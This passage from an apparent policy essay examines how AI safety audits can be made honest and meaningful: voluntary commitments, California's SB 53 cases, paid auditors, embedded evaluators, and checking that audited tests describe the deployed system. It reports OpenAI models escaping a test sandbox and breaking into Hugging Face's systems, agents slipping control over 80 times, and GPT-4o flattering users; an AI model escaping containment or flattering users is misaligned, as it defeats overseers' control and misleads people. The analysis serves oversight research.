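AI companies have also made promises that carried no penalty. Sixteen of them signed commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as adversarial testing and protecting their models from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

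Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but its individual scores can't produce an average that high.) A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and a careful company might keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores are also poor evidence of compliance. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

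It is easier to check whether a company has published a document. Twenty companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Eight of them still hadn't by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The companies that did publish frameworks often promised little in them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect how new the field is. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used noncommittal phrases such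 as "may consider", which make it hard to establish that a company broke a promise.

xAI made an unusually specific promise in August 2025. As Gallagher recounts, it ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and explained that the rule didn't apply to coding models. Outsiders noticed the discrepancy because xAI had published a number.

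Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits the worry that a ban on false statements encourages vague promises. The company already had a detailed voluntary policy, but it published a separate, thinner framework to comply with the law. Gallagher complains that this framework sets out levels of risk without binding the company to any particular response. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher relies on research by the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues.

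### California's first cases

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's framework also required protection against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company hadn't put it in place.

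OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the framework was "ambiguous" and the extra protection applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

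The parties disagreed about what the promise meant, so a signature wouldn't have resolved the dispute. An executive could have signed a statement of compliance in good faith under OpenAI's reading, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that without routine verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

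In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual restrictions switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because it caused no injury or catastrophe and happened during a safety evaluation. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

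California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. SB 53 was meant to keep statements like these truthful, but the state brought the case under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53's penalty clause.

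Those older laws may be more frightening. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a requested penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. But a company that misleads many people can commit an enormous number of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At $2,500, a court would need to find 20,000 violations for the penalties to match the $50 million gain from an early release. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

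OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case may also affect how much other developers disclose. OpenAI supplied part of the evidence by telling the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint also accuses it of withholding the details. Developers will have a reason to report their own failures if the court punishes the withholding more heavily than the incidents. But SB 53 does not reduce penalties for developers that report their own failures, and if OpenAI's disclosure mainly adds to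 its penalty, others will have a reason to keep quiet.

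## Do auditors paid by the audited company report honestly?

A developer that worries about what it discloses will also worry about what its auditor discloses. Under Illinois's law, as in most industries with mandatory audits, the company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that finds the 19 failed safeguard tests can report them and perhaps lose the client, or decide that they weren't material. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the incentive to go easy on the company, because the auditor also wants to be hired again next year.

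### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees if the auditor had done all the work.

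Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, which the researchers picked at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
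- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

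The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants it was randomly assigned than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than better firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The reduction was clear for water pollution, but for air pollution it could have been due to chance. The overall reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest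 1% of readings.

Nobody knows which of the four changes improved the auditors' reporting, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomized.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client, and penalties for false reports, but the audits were still largely false. Similar rules for AI auditors will probably do less to ensure honest reporting than their wording suggests.

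The size of the improvement probably doesn't carry over to AI auditing. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently didn't take readings, and nobody has shown anything comparable among AI evaluators. The Gujarat regulator also had real power, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An honest report on a chatbot's safeguard will change little if the company can ignore it or pay a small fine.

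AI audits are also harder to re-check. The engineers in Gujarat used the auditors' methods and compared the result with a numerical limit, but most AI companies haven't promised a number. Even if they promised a miss rate, honest auditors' counts would differ by chance. If a safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, auditors who each try 3,000 will see three misses on average, but about one in 20 will see none and about one in 12 will see six or more. A bonus for matching a second team's count would therefore partly reward luck. It would be better for the second team to rerun the auditor's own requests on the file with the same hash and grade the responses again, since a difference would then point to an error or tampering.

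There are also far fewer companies to audit. With only six developers a year, re-checking one audit in five would mean about one re-check a year, and a lenient auditor might accept that risk. The regulator would do better to re-check a random part of every audit.

### Making auditors sign, and inspecting their work

Financial regulators have mostly let companies pay their own auditors and have tried to make the auditors more accountable, for example by requiring the lead auditor's personal signature. Illinois will require this signature for AI audits.

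Britain began requiring lead audit partners to sign their reports on company accounts in 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that companies then manipulated their earnings less and that auditors expressed reservations more often. Audit fees also rose. But the rule took effect just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no improvement from a similar rule in the Netherlands, and Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of improvement after American audit firms had to start naming their lead partners in 2017. A signature may help a little, but it's unlikely to make up for a strong financial interest in keeping the client.

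The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms, but some countries used to keep its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide.

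Inspection hasn't made audits reliable. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately include riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. Inspections also have to be unpredictable. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from former PCAOB staff it had hired, and used them to improve its files. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges.

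### The PIP breast implants

Paid certifiers can also fail because they check the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required approval from a notified body, the type of outside assessor that the EU AI Act uses for some AI systems. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested an implant or examined the company's purchasing records. Meanwhile, PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and its founder later admitted that he had staff hide this from TÜV. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

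The fee may not have caused the failure. A certifier paid by the state could also have missed the silicone if it had announced every visit and checked only the quality system. TÜV presented itself as a victim of the fraud, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence of a problem. French judges later found TÜV negligent, while Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim. But a certifier that depends on the manufacturer's fees has little reason to do more than the rules require. The EU has since required surprise audits of device makers at least once every five years.

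An AI auditor who reviews a developer's testing procedure on a date agreed months earlier would be in much the same position as TÜV, because the developer could switch to a better version of the safeguard just for the visit.

### The first Digital Services Act audits

In the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each legal duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

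The first reports appeared in late 2024. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, even though their auditors found they met most of their individual duties. Auditors, including the large accounting firms, were therefore willing to report violations by clients that paid them, which is some evidence against the most cynical view of paid audits.

The criticism mostly concerned what the auditors had failed to question. Daniel Holznagel, a German jurist, complained in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025) that some had deferred to the platforms' own readings of the law and had declined to judge matters that the European Commission was already investigating. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject these benchmarks, but it may have nothing better to use for a duty as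 vague as reducing "systemic risks". This deference is harder to detect than a false pollution reading because the auditor doesn't have to write anything untrue.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work in-house. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

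According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can object publicly to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing what they cover. Anthropic restricts information about architecture because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. METR keeps the team separate by not sharing its work with other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

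METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established practice. He says six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic's arrangement is also voluntary, whereas a bank can't tell its examiners to leave.

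OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November give its four assessors considerably less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarizes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

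Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they may interview. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. In the case of the safeguard, those messages might be the only record of an engineer complaining about the 19 failed tests.

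Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because readers can then treat the refusal as evidence.

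| | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses the scope | Who can redact or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Largely METR | Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Donors | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Both, by agreement | The same, and OpenAI must attest to unconfirmed statements by staff |
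| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | The company | The statute and the company's own promises | The company redacts the public copy |

Goodfire's role is closest to a consultant's. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the company also plans to help debug OpenAI's models and improve their alignment. If Goodfire later reported on whether those models were safe, it would be judging its own work, which California forbids its registered auditors to do.

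OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to interview more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. There is a standard for outside evaluations in general, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes AEF-1, to which METR's staff contributed, as covering independence, access and transparency. Such a standard lets evaluators refuse poor terms together, so that a company can't simply turn to another evaluator. But the standard doesn't bind developers, and an evaluator that badly wants access can still accept worse terms.

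### Dependence without a fee

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, though it does use a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. It would be close to the ideal auditor if payment by the audited company were the only problem.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left.

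METR also admits that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgment about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. Few auditors would volunteer this, which makes the rest of the report more credible. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund wouldn't be enough, because the companies also control access, and an evaluator that offends one of them may not get back in. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois gives its auditors, would address this better than any change in who pays.

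### AI auditors that share the developer's blind spots

Evaluators with too much to read will use AI to help. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

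Such agents have no fee to protect, but they may make the same mistakes as the system under audit. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- **Control of the auditor.** Self-review gets 0, another team in the same company gets 1, and an outside firm that the company pays gets 2. Only an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access, gets 3.
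- **Shared technology.** An AI auditor with the same model and tools as the audited system gets 0. A 3 requires AI models that have no components in common with the system, or ordinary programs that anyone can rerun. If either side won't disclose its technology, the grade can't exceed 1.
- **Evidence.** The system's own account of what it did gets 0 and ordinary company logs get 1. Signed records with an outside witness get 2, and records from attested hardware get 3.

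The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a paid outside firm that relies on ordinary company logs gets at most 1. It would get 0 if it analyzed the logs with the model it was auditing. Even a donor-funded evaluator could be tempted to use the model this way if the developer gave it free access.

An AI grader that shares technology with the safeguard it checks may miss the same harmful requests. Suppose the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and the grader fails equally often. The grader will overlook only 1 in 1,000 of the safeguard's misses if their errors are independent, but about half of them if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

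Adding more graders of the same kind doesn't solve this. A formula from survey sampling, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent graders equivalent to n graders whose errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0.5, two graders are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten to 1.82, and a thousand to just under 2. The result approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at that correlation any number of AI auditors from the same model family would be equivalent to at most two independent auditors. The 0.5 is an illustration, and nobody has established the true figure for auditing work.

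Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often various audits would find and report the type of fault each is worst at finding. An outside firm that uses the developer's own model family would do so 8.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for an in-house team with different technology and attested records. On these figures, a company would gain more from changing the auditor's tools than from changing who employs the auditor.

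But the percentages depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed. For example, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system, and that an in-house team reports 60% of the faults it finds while a paid outside firm reports 90%. One value was measured, but on AI models judging text, not auditing. Reasonable changes to the assumptions move the estimate for an ordinary in-house audit with same-family AI from 5.9% to between 2% and 15.7%. That range covers only the faults such an audit could detect. For faults that leave no trustworthy record, the estimate is zero regardless of the other values, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that nobody can find them.

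The 90% assumed for paid outside firms looks especially optimistic compared with the results from Gujarat. The readings there imply that auditors hired by the plants reported only about 35% of the violations, compared with about 86% under the new rules. AI evaluators may well be more honest than that, but the model assumes that it matters little who pays, so it can't show that this is true.

### Other ways to pay and choose auditors

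Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

With a pooled fund, all developers would pay a levy and the fund would pay the auditors. The PCAOB already gets its budget from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so collecting the money shouldn't be difficult. But if each developer still chose its own auditor, lenient auditors would get more work.

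A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors, preferably at random from a qualified list so that officials can't send a weak auditor to a favored company. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organizations could audit a frontier AI developer, and many of those have worked with several developers. A random draw might therefore often pick an auditor with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise.

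Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits because they pay for accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s. But an insurer cares only about losses that its policy covers. Suppose a $3 million audit would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The audit would be worth $10 million to society, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million would save only $500,000, so it wouldn't pay for the audit. Insurer-paid audits therefore suit common, moderate harms better than catastrophes.

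Auditing the auditors makes dishonesty riskier for them, even though the audited company still pays them. Besides the PCAOB-style body they propose, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality, which could start without new legislation.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The auditor's fee no longer comes directly from the client | The company can still choose a lenient auditor |
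| Assignment by a regulator | The company can't shop for an auditor | A low fee can still lead to skimped work |
| Insurer-paid audits | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a covered risk | Losses above the policy limit |
| Audits of auditors | Auditors risk penalties for bad work | The company still chooses and pays |

Duflo and colleagues argue that each of these measures depends on the others. A fixed fee doesn't stop a plant from shopping for an auditor, random assignment fails if the fee is too low to cover the work, and a company can still bribe an auditor if nobody repeats the measurements. Re-checks would be the easiest to add to the AI audits that lawmakers have already planned, because they don't change who chooses or pays the auditor. By themselves, though, they give auditors only a weak reason to be honest, since a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. They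 would probably work best where an auditor that fails one can lose its business, as could happen in California if the state treated a false report as grounds for removal from its registry.

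## Does the audited evidence describe the system in use?

An honest auditor can still publish a misleading report. Suppose an auditor reports in March that version 4 of a safeguard caught all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. By June, a customer who reads the report may be using a different model, or version 4 with a looser blocking threshold. The reported test may also have been the only one of 20 in which the safeguard caught every request, and the safeguard may work better in tests than with real users. Auditors need a different check for each of these problems.

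### Is it the same model?

Most research on this question concerns resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. A reseller can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the text that comes back.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access whose services appear in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (connections to a particular model) at three of these resellers. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness,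 so a safety test run through a reseller could understate or overstate the official model's harmfulness. A fingerprint check gives only probabilistic evidence of which model is in use, and a reseller can switch models after passing it.

Early attempts to detect model substitution were discouraging. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers had reached about 98% on unrelated models. A statistical comparison of outputs worked better for large models but was useless when the provider substituted only 20% of the answers.

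Newer methods do much better at detecting a complete swap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colors. How often each option is picked differs from one model to another. The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from a trusted source. The auditor then puts each question to the reseller 50 times, checks whether the reseller's answers differ from the trusted ones by more than chance would explain, and combines the five results. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and its 250 requests to the reseller cost at most five cents.

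Swaps are harder to detect when only some requests go to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses random numbers and strings in a similar way. When 30% of requests went to another model, its method detected the swap 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. Those figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differ enough to tell apart.

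A difference doesn't prove fraud, either. The same researchers compared 15 pairs of providers that sold the same model, and their test flagged 14 of the pairs because of differences in compression and software. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, adding an instruction to answer directly or in lowercase triggered an alarm at least 99% of the time for one DeepSeek model, even though the model hadn't changed.

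These methods would help less if the developer made the switch, because the developer is normally the trusted source. An auditor could get around this by recording the model's favorites during the audit for customers to compare against later. But the comparison would identify only the chatbot's model. If the developer loosened the safeguard's threshold, the comparison would not detect it, because the chatbot would still prefer the same colors.

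Hardware attestation can also cover the threshold, if the enclave includes the threshold in the hash. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust solution, and found that it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. But it covers only the machine that answers. Scher and Thiergart point out that a claim about every copy of a model is hard to verify because inspectors must know about every copy. A developer could truthfully attest to its public service while selling selected customers a version with the safeguard switched off.

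### When does an audit expire?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. An audit completed on April 24 would have been out of date the next day, and a yearly audit could easily have missed the episode.

Repeating the company's existing tests wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI later said the update had looked good in its standard evaluations and in small trials with users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked flattery.

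Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. For the safeguard, the auditor might write that the result applies to version 4 at its March threshold, for the kinds of requests users sent in March, and expires on September 30.

They also suggest checking different things on different schedules. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review at regular intervals is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Settings and the behavior of the developer's interface may change at any time, so software can monitor them continuously.

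Someone has to decide which changes are big enough to trigger a review. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", and California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model. In both cases, the developer makes the first judgment and has a reason to consider a change minor. Requiring a new audit whenever the hash changes would remove that discretion, but even trivial corrections would then require an audit.

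A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the safeguard test automatically, with fresh requests from the auditor, after any change to the file or the threshold. The human auditors would return for a new model, a serious incident or a failed rerun.

An expiry date is still necessary because the system can become less safe without changing. If someone finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguard and shares it online, the miss rate will rise while every hash stays the same.

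Continuous monitoring could catch this, but how soon depends on the size of the change. Suppose an auditor sends the safeguard 100 new harmful requests a day, including phrasings that have recently appeared online. If the miss rate jumps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, there is an 87% chance of at least one miss on the first day. If it only doubles to 2 in 1,000, the auditor should expect six misses in 30 days instead of three. Even at the old rate, the safeguard would miss six or more requests in about one month out of 12, so the auditor might need several months to be confident that the rate had changed.

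### The other 19 tests

A developer can also mislead people with a current test of the right model by withholding less favorable tests. If the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, a test of 3,000 such requests has only about a 5% chance of finding no misses. But a developer who runs the test 20 times without disclosing the number of attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one result with no misses.

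Testing a small model costs about 36 cents in GPU time, so all 20 attempts would cost about $7. But repeating the test works only if the safeguard's miss rate is close to the limit. If it misses 2 in 1,000, 20 attempts give only about a 5% chance of a clean result, and if it misses 1 in 50, a clean result is practically impossible.

A reader who saw all 20 tests wouldn't be misled, and would learn more from the 19 that failed than from the one that passed. Together the tests contain 60,000 requests and about 60 misses, which puts the miss rate very close to 1 in 1,000.

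Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private models there in a single month before releasing Llama 4. A few favored companies could test many versions and withdraw scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies, but their analysis drew on about two million votes.

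People who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking would have downloaded a different version from the one ranked. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from the site's operator that the version Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked version gave longer answers with frequent emoticons.

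Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private models, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. An audit regime could adopt the first rule by requiring the executive's signed statement to list every run of the safeguard test.

Another remedy is for customers to specify the audit they require. *Attestable Audit* recommends this because a developer can run many audits in an enclave and show only the favorable certificates. Specifying the audit prevents the developer from choosing an easier one, but not from repeating the required one until it passes.

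Registering runs in advance makes missing results visible. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) signed and timestamped a list of 30 planned runs of a simulated market before any began. Each run then produced a signed receipt linked to the previous one. When they withheld one result, their software reported the coverage as inconclusive instead of passing it. The record-keeping added 0.021% to the computing time. But the system can't detect a run that nobody registered, and in this prototype one operator controlled all the keys.

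There is some evidence from medicine that registering trials changes what researchers report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American government-funded trials of heart treatments from before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

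An append-only log lets a developer add entries but not remove them, so it protects results only after they have been entered. To stop the developer from leaving runs out, the auditor should keep the test requests secret and release a new set only when the developer registers an attempt. Every attempt at the official test would then leave a record, though the developer could still practice privately on its own requests, which is ordinary engineering.

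### Records that cover only part of the system

A record from which nothing has been removed can still describe less than readers think it does. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports an example from Certisyn, a verification technology company that had recorded hashes of what it found at 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its built-in limit. The other eight had exceeded the limit after decompression.

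A hash of half a page is still valid, and Certisyn could have signed it and had an outsider witness it, but none of these steps would have revealed that the other half was missing. Software that compared only page lengths would also have missed nearly all the changes in the records, since 294 of the 298 pages whose contents had changed were still the same length. These figures come from a company's study of its own records and concern web pages rather than AI tests, so they don't show how common the problem is in AI audits.

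The same thing could easily happen to the safeguard test. Suppose the test software runs out of time after 2,000 of the 3,000 requests and signs the log anyway. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 requests without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 1.5 in 1,000, but a reader who sees a valid signature on "the safeguard test" may assume it covers all 3,000.

Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt a proposal by Certisyn's Joel Hillier that every important record should declare its scope. The declaration has three parts:

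- whether the observation finished;
- which population it came from;
- what the record excludes, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

If a record lacks this declaration, an auditor may use it only as evidence about the part that someone observed. The final report also gives the share of important records that include the declaration.

For the safeguard, the exclusions could matter most. Suppose the developer left out 30 requests because the safeguard took too long to judge them. If the chatbot answers whenever the safeguard is too slow, those 30 are misses, and the true miss rate in the test is 1 in 100.

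The declaration should also describe what was running during the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that silently failed to load most of its rules. Its name and version were correct, and a hash of the package would have been correct too. An auditor would have noticed the problem only by checking which rules were active.

### Volkswagen's diesel tests

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had equipped its diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The cars ran their pollution controls fully in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

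The remedies for the other problems wouldn't have exposed this, because the laboratory tested the right cars with the same software that customers had, and its readings were accurate. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017.

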